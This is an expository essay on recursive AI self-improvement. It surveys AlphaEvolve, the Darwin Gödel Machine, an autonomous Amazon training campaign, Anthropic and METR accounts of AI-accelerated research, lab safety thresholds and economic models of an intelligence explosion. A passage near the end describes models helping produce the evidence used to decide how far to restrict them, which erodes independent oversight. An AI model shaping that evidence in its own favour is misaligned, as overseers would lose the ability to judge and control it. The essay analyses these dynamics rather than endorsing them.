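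Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported the first results in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Their system, also called AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and a faster routine that cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. Gemini models proposed the code changes, so they helped speed up the training of their successors. But halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

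The evaluator, the language model's weights and the evolutionary procedure all stay fixed during an AlphaEvolve run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that although AlphaEvolve could search far more candidates than experts could, the experts had to work out what they wanted it to search for. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

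Other researchers have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's private software.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve edits programs for other people to use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code. The first agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of 80 iterations then works as follows:

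1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes the feature into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.
4. Promising agents attempt more tasks, up to 200, to give a better estimate of their ability.

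A new agent can join the archive as long as it can still modify itself, even if it doesn't beat its parent. Its score matters later, when the search picks parents. If selection followed the stated proportions exactly, an agent that scored 40% and had four offspring would become a parent half as often as one that scored 20% and had one. The lenient entry rule helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

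The best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. It had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose between them. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate search raised the score from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks it used. On the full benchmark the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably because the search had partly selected agents that got lucky on those 50 tasks.

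The changes carried over to other settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

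In one comparison, the first agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never worked on their successors. The early gains were of a similar kind, but they soon tapered off. Improved agents were apparently better at improving agents, at least for a while. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent that matched the best open agents designed by people, but not the best commercial ones.

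The search could not change the language model's weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Later systems relax some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel and Red Queen systems change how the search picks parents and who evaluates the work. Live-SWE-Agent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit its own procedure for self-modification, with gains in more than one domain.

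Gains from changing only the software around a model seem to run out eventually. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) records 13 rounds of edits to the harness (the prompts, tools and control software) of a 4-billion-parameter model. Of the 26 edits proposed, two per round, a judge accepted 18 and the system kept ten. The score on 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.204 in the first round, but only to 0.225 by the third. The researchers removed components one by one and found that the gains depended on only four of the ten edits. Measurement was also a problem. One harness's score fell from 0.305 to 0.269 when the researchers let the model read more text at once, a drop larger than the gains of the second and third rounds combined.

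### An autonomous training campaign

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, automated a larger part of the work. Their system at Amazon carried out post-training, which teaches particular skills to a model that has already learned to predict text. It trained a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron to score highly in a public competition on logic puzzles. The system ran for four rounds over several weeks, and nobody intervened between the initial setup and the final submission.

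People prepared a working set of training code, data tools and tests, which the system could copy but not overwrite. In each round, eight coding agents started from a copy of this set. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of data. They edited the code, launched the training runs, fixed failures and wrote up the results. Another agent summarised the evidence, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search policy for the next round. The meta agent worked under a constitution that it could read but not change.

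| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026. In the third round, the system raised its development score, the internal measure it used to compare models, but its leaderboard score barely moved. Most of the apparent improvement came from equation puzzles, where the score rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. When the agents then gave those puzzles less weight, the score on them fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The next search policy therefore called for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score.

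Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The result is useful, since a system that kept maximising the development score would have wasted the last round. But the system worked out that the proxy had failed in this particular case by using a standard that people had given it. The constitution already stated that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the gap between the two scores was a signal to watch. Most research has no leaderboard to show whether a proxy has failed.

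The leaderboard was also not a fully independent test, because the system read it after every round and used it to choose its next experiments. The last improvement was one hundredth of a point, and nobody has repeated the campaign. Shi and colleagues later ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. It completed those runs, but they had no human results at those sizes to compare with.

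The design limits accumulation, because no round started from the previous round's winning code. The search policy did carry over, including recommended settings and a growing list of dead ends. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's intermediate work, as a human team would, but unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes until the results were no longer comparable. The Fermat agents could safely build on one another's lemmas because Lean checked each one. A training recipe has no such check, so the Amazon system kept returning to a version that people had verified.

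### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Companies use AI on much larger projects than these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

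How much the eightfold figure overstates the gain depends on how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, concludes that the figure implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output, if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. In one standard economic model, output is multiplied by 8^s, where s is the share of working time spent on coding. If coding takes half the time, output is 2.8 times as high as before. The gain is smaller if the new code is wordier than the old.

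In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a third party should conduct such surveys, and that Anthropic should state its own view of the speed-up more precisely.

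Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast.

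In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

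Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these figures hold generally, the model would choose better than the researcher overall only if at least about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns.

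Anthropic controlled the data in all of these cases, and in the last one its own model was the judge. The essay also acknowledges that people still do some of the work, including setting goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach has failed. Chen and colleagues use the essay to frame their survey but do not treat it as evidence, and they note that outsiders can observe the most advanced work only through what the companies publish.

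### METR's assessment

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

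The public part of the argument uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers in the index, the estimate is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

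Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the trend to a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models fit that explanation badly.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" of this.

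METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. This is a better basis for trust than a company's own report, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

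### Time horizons

METR has more control over its tests of public models, because it chooses the tasks and runs them itself. It summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

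1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 4 hours and b at 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. So a horizon of 4 hours doesn't mean that people can rely on the model for four hours of work.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

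Long tasks are hard to calibrate because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that, of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. Most of the tasks involve software, and a person wrote a clear goal for each one, so the horizon doesn't measure the ability to decide what to work on.

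### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

The evidence on research judgment in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is more favourable to AI than the evidence from Anthropic's test of wrong turns. *TasteVal* gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. They designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing time for experiments counts as having twice the expert's taste.

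Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The trend in final scores had not changed in the same way, so models had mainly become quicker to reach good results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and a larger group might have produced a better attempt for comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems private, which prevents models from training on them but also means outsiders can't examine them.

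This is one of the few tests in which an AI system beat specialists at a part of research that involves judgment. But the problem was set in advance, and an experiment's score quickly showed whether the last idea had worked.

Choosing a research problem gives no such feedback, and models do worse at it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches. The comparison rewards predicting what researchers did, so a better idea that nobody pursued would get no credit.

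Anthropic asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Other researchers agreed with their choices about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. As with *SoundnessBench*, the score measures only agreement with experts.

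### What "self" refers to

None of these systems improves itself in a strict sense. AlphaEvolve edits other programs. The Amazon agents trained a model to solve puzzles, but that model did not run the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but it can't change the language model that the code is built around. Claude helps to build a successor with different weights, at a company that supplies the goals, the chips and the money. A sceptic can argue that the company is improving itself and using AI as one of its tools, much as engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. Some sceptics also suspect a commercial motive. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who found "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay along with a lot of sincere belief.

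A believer can answer that Good's argument needs only a series of machines, each of which designs a better one, rather than a machine that modifies itself. How capable a successor becomes does not depend on whether it counts as the same system.

That answer is right about capability, but the sceptic's point still matters for the comparison with builders. If people are part of the system, a doubled rate of progress shows that people with AI outdo people without it, but not that AI alone outdoes people. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration doesn't show this either, because the work might stop altogether without the people.

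Chen and colleagues usefully classify self-improvement loops by who validates the improvement. In nearly all the work they survey, an automatic signal drives the improvement, but people audit the results and decide what to deploy. The Amazon campaign came closer to running without people and finished slightly below the best human entry.

### Rules that companies can amend

Companies do this work under rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress by AI, which can apply based on what the company has observed or what it expects. Deciding whether Anthropic had reached that threshold took most of 2026.

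In its February risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

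METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

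At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

A fixed wait slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. If each generation takes 90 days of work and the work can't start without the newest model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 16%. If AI cuts the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle. The effect is smaller when researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

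OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the higher of its two thresholds at either fully automated AI research or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI commits to halting development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and another for AI that can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost. Doubling the rate of progress would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard but might well count as substantial under Google DeepMind's framework.

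Whether such rules are fixed depends on whether the system includes the company. They are fixed for the model, since Claude can't rewrite Anthropic's policy, just as the Amazon meta agent couldn't rewrite its constitution. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, judges whether it has been met, and can amend it. OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's essay describes similar pressure. It says the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front.

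Rules of this kind can slow the loop or stop it for a while, but they don't set a ceiling the way a proof checker's axioms do. They can also lose their independence from the models without anyone formally changing them. A Claude model already reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and another judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. If the company uses figures from assessments like these to decide whether it has reached a threshold, the models help produce the evidence people use to decide how far to restrict them.

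## Whether the gains accelerate or level off

Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, but this is not yet an intelligence explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, which compounding alone doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's score by 10 points, and each later round gains half as much as the one before. The total gain, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, never exceeds 20 points. If every round instead gains at least 10 points, the total eventually passes any level. If each round gains 10 points divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains keep shrinking but their total still has no limit. The system would then need 31 rounds to gain 40 points and 12,367 to gain 100.

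A system can pass its builders even if its total gain is limited. In the halving series, a system that starts 15 points behind them draws level after two rounds and passes them in the third. The length of each round also matters. If every round gains 10 points, and the first takes a year and each later one half as long as the one before, then infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

### The returns to research

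Economists often describe this kind of feedback with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt it to AI. In a common form, the model is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency (how much a given amount of computing achieves), R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as A rises.

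If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles R, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The outcome depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The table assumes no duplication, so λ is 1.

| Returns r | Time for each doubling of efficiency | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
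|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| 1 | The same as the last | 10 years |
| 2 | About 29% shorter than the last | 3.3 years |

Growth slows but never reaches a ceiling when r is below 1, is exponential when r is 1, and accelerates when r is above 1. In the model, an r of 2 gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. No real machine could do that, so the returns must eventually fall, but the model doesn't determine when.

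Under NOVA's discovery-cost law, D discoveries take about D^α attempts, which corresponds to returns of 1/α. Since α is above 1, growth would slow if research capacity rose only in proportion to the number of discoveries.

### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Thorstad

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers stated a premise that Good's argument needs. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations.

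Chalmers recognised that the thesis could fail. If a gain of 10% led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. He thought such diminishing returns unlikely near the human level, because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing comparable. But this comparison covers only a narrow range of ability, so it doesn't establish that returns stay high far above that range. Turing also built on other people's ideas, so his intelligence doesn't fully explain the result.

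Eliezer Yudkowsky made a concrete argument for acceleration in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

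In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. Over a few million years, human ancestors' brains grew about fourfold in volume, while their practical abilities grew far more. Natural selection apparently didn't have to work ever harder for each gain, so he concluded that returns to better cognitive design need not fall steeply. Language and culture complicate this evidence, because much of what people can do now comes from knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. The growth in abilities therefore supports the value of accumulated knowledge at least as much as the value of a better brain.

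Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. They need growth to be both fast and sustained, in some versions until machines are as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He compares the assumption of sustained growth with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past growth but predicted that the population, now a little over eight billion, would be infinite by 2026.

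Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put in far more money and labour.

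Yudkowsky's series would still accelerate under the semiconductor figures, however. If chips doubled every two years, an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the last. If researchers' speed also doubled each time, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before, and the whole series would take a little under five years instead of four. Research productivity can therefore fall while progress accelerates. The weaker part of Yudkowsky's argument is the assumption that everything speeds up with the researchers, because new chips also require factories and physical tests.

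Thorstad also asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow as fast as hardware. Fifty years of doublings every two years multiply hardware capacity by about 33 million, but it is hard to say in what sense computers have become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good objection to treating computing speed as a measure of intelligence. One reply is that the argument can instead use a narrower quantity, such as how much AI research a chip can do.

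His objections apply more strongly to machines that vastly surpass people than to machines that merely exceed their builders. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, although the growth later slowed. A similar temporary spurt in an AI system's abilities could take it past its builders.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

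He compares this with earlier estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column shows the results of applying the simple model above to the central estimates.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 years |
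| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 6 years |

Most of the ranges include 1, so this evidence fits both acceleration and slowing. The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If progress came mainly from growth in computing for experiments, his efficiency figure would imply returns of only about 0.77.

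Estimates of efficiency progress differ even more. Tadepalli cites one source that estimates it at about 3.2-fold a year and another that implies only about 9% a year. The lower figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If efficiency gains inherently depend on scale, better software would achieve much less without more chips. But the pattern may reflect what companies were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies that expected to use more computing had little reason to search for methods that work best without it.

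Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires large enough returns on both.

One estimate of the returns on capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths, and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. It treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, so it counts a researcher's two-minute decision about what to study next as already automated. The true returns could be much lower if such decisions are automated last.

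In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out computing for experiments. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

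Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this threshold with the productivity that companies report. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points, and Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Even if that gain was real, it works out at about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

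They conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Their figure is an average over more than a year, so the latest models could have been above the threshold while the average was below it. METR's later finding that progress had sped up doesn't settle whether the loop had become self-sustaining, because the companies were also spending more on computing and staff.

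### Testing for runaway growth

Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose looking for an explosion directly in records of capability. Let I be a capability score that starts at I₀ and grows at a rate of at least a·I^p. If p is above 1, the score becomes infinite no later than

I₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

With I₀ = 1, a = 0.1 per year and p = 2, the score becomes infinite after ten years. With p = 1 and a still exactly 0.1 per year, it rises about 22,000-fold in a century but never becomes infinite.

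A company would estimate p by measuring the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the score rises by 1%. An estimate reliably above 1 would be evidence of runaway growth if power, memory and data transfer were not limiting progress at the time. Anbar Jafari and colleagues also prove that a cap on such resources can rule out infinite growth, as long as improvement per unit of resources rises at most in proportion to capability. Even then, capability could double every month.

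The test depends heavily on how people measure capability. A score that doubles every year gives p = 1, but the logarithm of the same score rises by a constant amount each year and gives p = 0. Anbar Jafari and colleagues mistakenly state that rescaling the benchmark results this way makes no difference. Their proposed score also measures how close a model's errors are to an irreducible minimum, so it has a maximum and could never become infinite, however capable the model was. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by multiplying the effects around the whole loop, so the units of capability cancel.

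### Compute, experiments and human review

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that the part of a task that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

A hypothetical research project takes 100 days: 60 for coding and analysis, 25 for running experiments, and 15 for people to choose the direction and review the results. If AI does the coding and analysis a hundred times as fast, that work takes 0.6 days and the whole project takes 40.6, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Making the coding and analysis infinitely fast would save only another 0.6 days. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.3, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, the experiments take about 11 days and the overall speed-up rises to about 3.8 times, with the 15 days of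 human work making up more than half of the project's remaining time.

In mathematics, a proof checker can take over much of the review. Elsewhere, a company could save time by reviewing less, but more errors would then reach the library and the results built on it. The ceiling set by Amdahl's law therefore holds only while the remaining work stays the same, and it rises if AI also learns to do the review.

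The law also assumes that extra work on some tasks can't make up for less work on others. So if AI does 90% of research tasks and people do the rest at their old speed, research can speed up at most tenfold. Tadepalli allows extra work on the automated tasks to compensate partly, much as careful analysis can make up for a smaller experiment. Under his central assumption about how much it compensates, the limit is about 370-fold. This assumption accounts for much of the difference between a modest speed-up and an explosion, and nobody has good data on it.

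Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing, which is how well one can replace the other. They collected data on staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should shift strongly towards computing as it gets cheaper relative to wages. With computing fixed, adding research labour can keep raising progress if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

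Their basic version counts the raw amount of computing for research, and its estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, if labour and computing have equal weight, ten times as much labour would raise research effort about 4.6-fold, and software alone could drive an explosion if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and each of these needs more computing as the models grow. Its estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments, so software alone almost certainly could not cause an explosion.

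The data don't show which of the two versions is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs.

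A company can also raise the limit by buying more chips with the revenue its models bring in. That feedback is slower than software research because someone has to build the factories, power supply and data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even without a shortage of chips, AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose a training run has two stages that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Eliminating that stage would halve the total and leave nothing more to gain. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which self-improvement accelerates while easy gains last, then slows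 until AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

### Whether narrow gains combine

Suppose developers build a separate self-improvement loop for every task that has a good verifier, and each loop levels off above the level of the best person. The result would be an impressive collection of abilities, but perhaps not a superintelligence.

Large projects need many abilities at once. If a project needs ten, and a system succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the other 30% of the time, it completes the project about 27% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong abilities raises this only to 30%, while doubling the weak one raises it to about 55%. A system can therefore keep adding tools while its weakest ability limits every project that depends on it. On this toolbox view, verified gains produce a system that is superhuman at coding and mathematics but mediocre at deciding what is worth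 doing.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen during an explosion. In one of their models, "narrow" capabilities improve algorithms and "broad" ones are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop, so AI could improve at AI research at an accelerating rate without a similar acceleration in law or management.

The case for combination is that a system could use its superhuman narrow abilities to remove its weaknesses. For instance, it might find a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples, which would let it learn tasks with little data. It could also write simulators to check answers to questions that lacked a good verifier. Accepted theorems already become new checks in mathematics, and Absolute Zero got better at mathematics by practicing on programs.

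This is probably the most plausible route from bounded loops to superintelligence, but someone would still have to confirm that a new learning algorithm improves judgment in fields like law or research strategy, which lack good verifiers. There is little evidence on how far gains carry over. Chen and colleagues know of no measurement, in the papers they survey, of whether one system carries its methods from improving its answers to improving its evaluator and then its research.

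In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They are starting a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. This counts against the idea that skill at verifiable tasks automatically brings skill at open-ended ones, though agents could be improving at open-ended research while still falling short of publishable work. The repeated tests should show whether they are improving.

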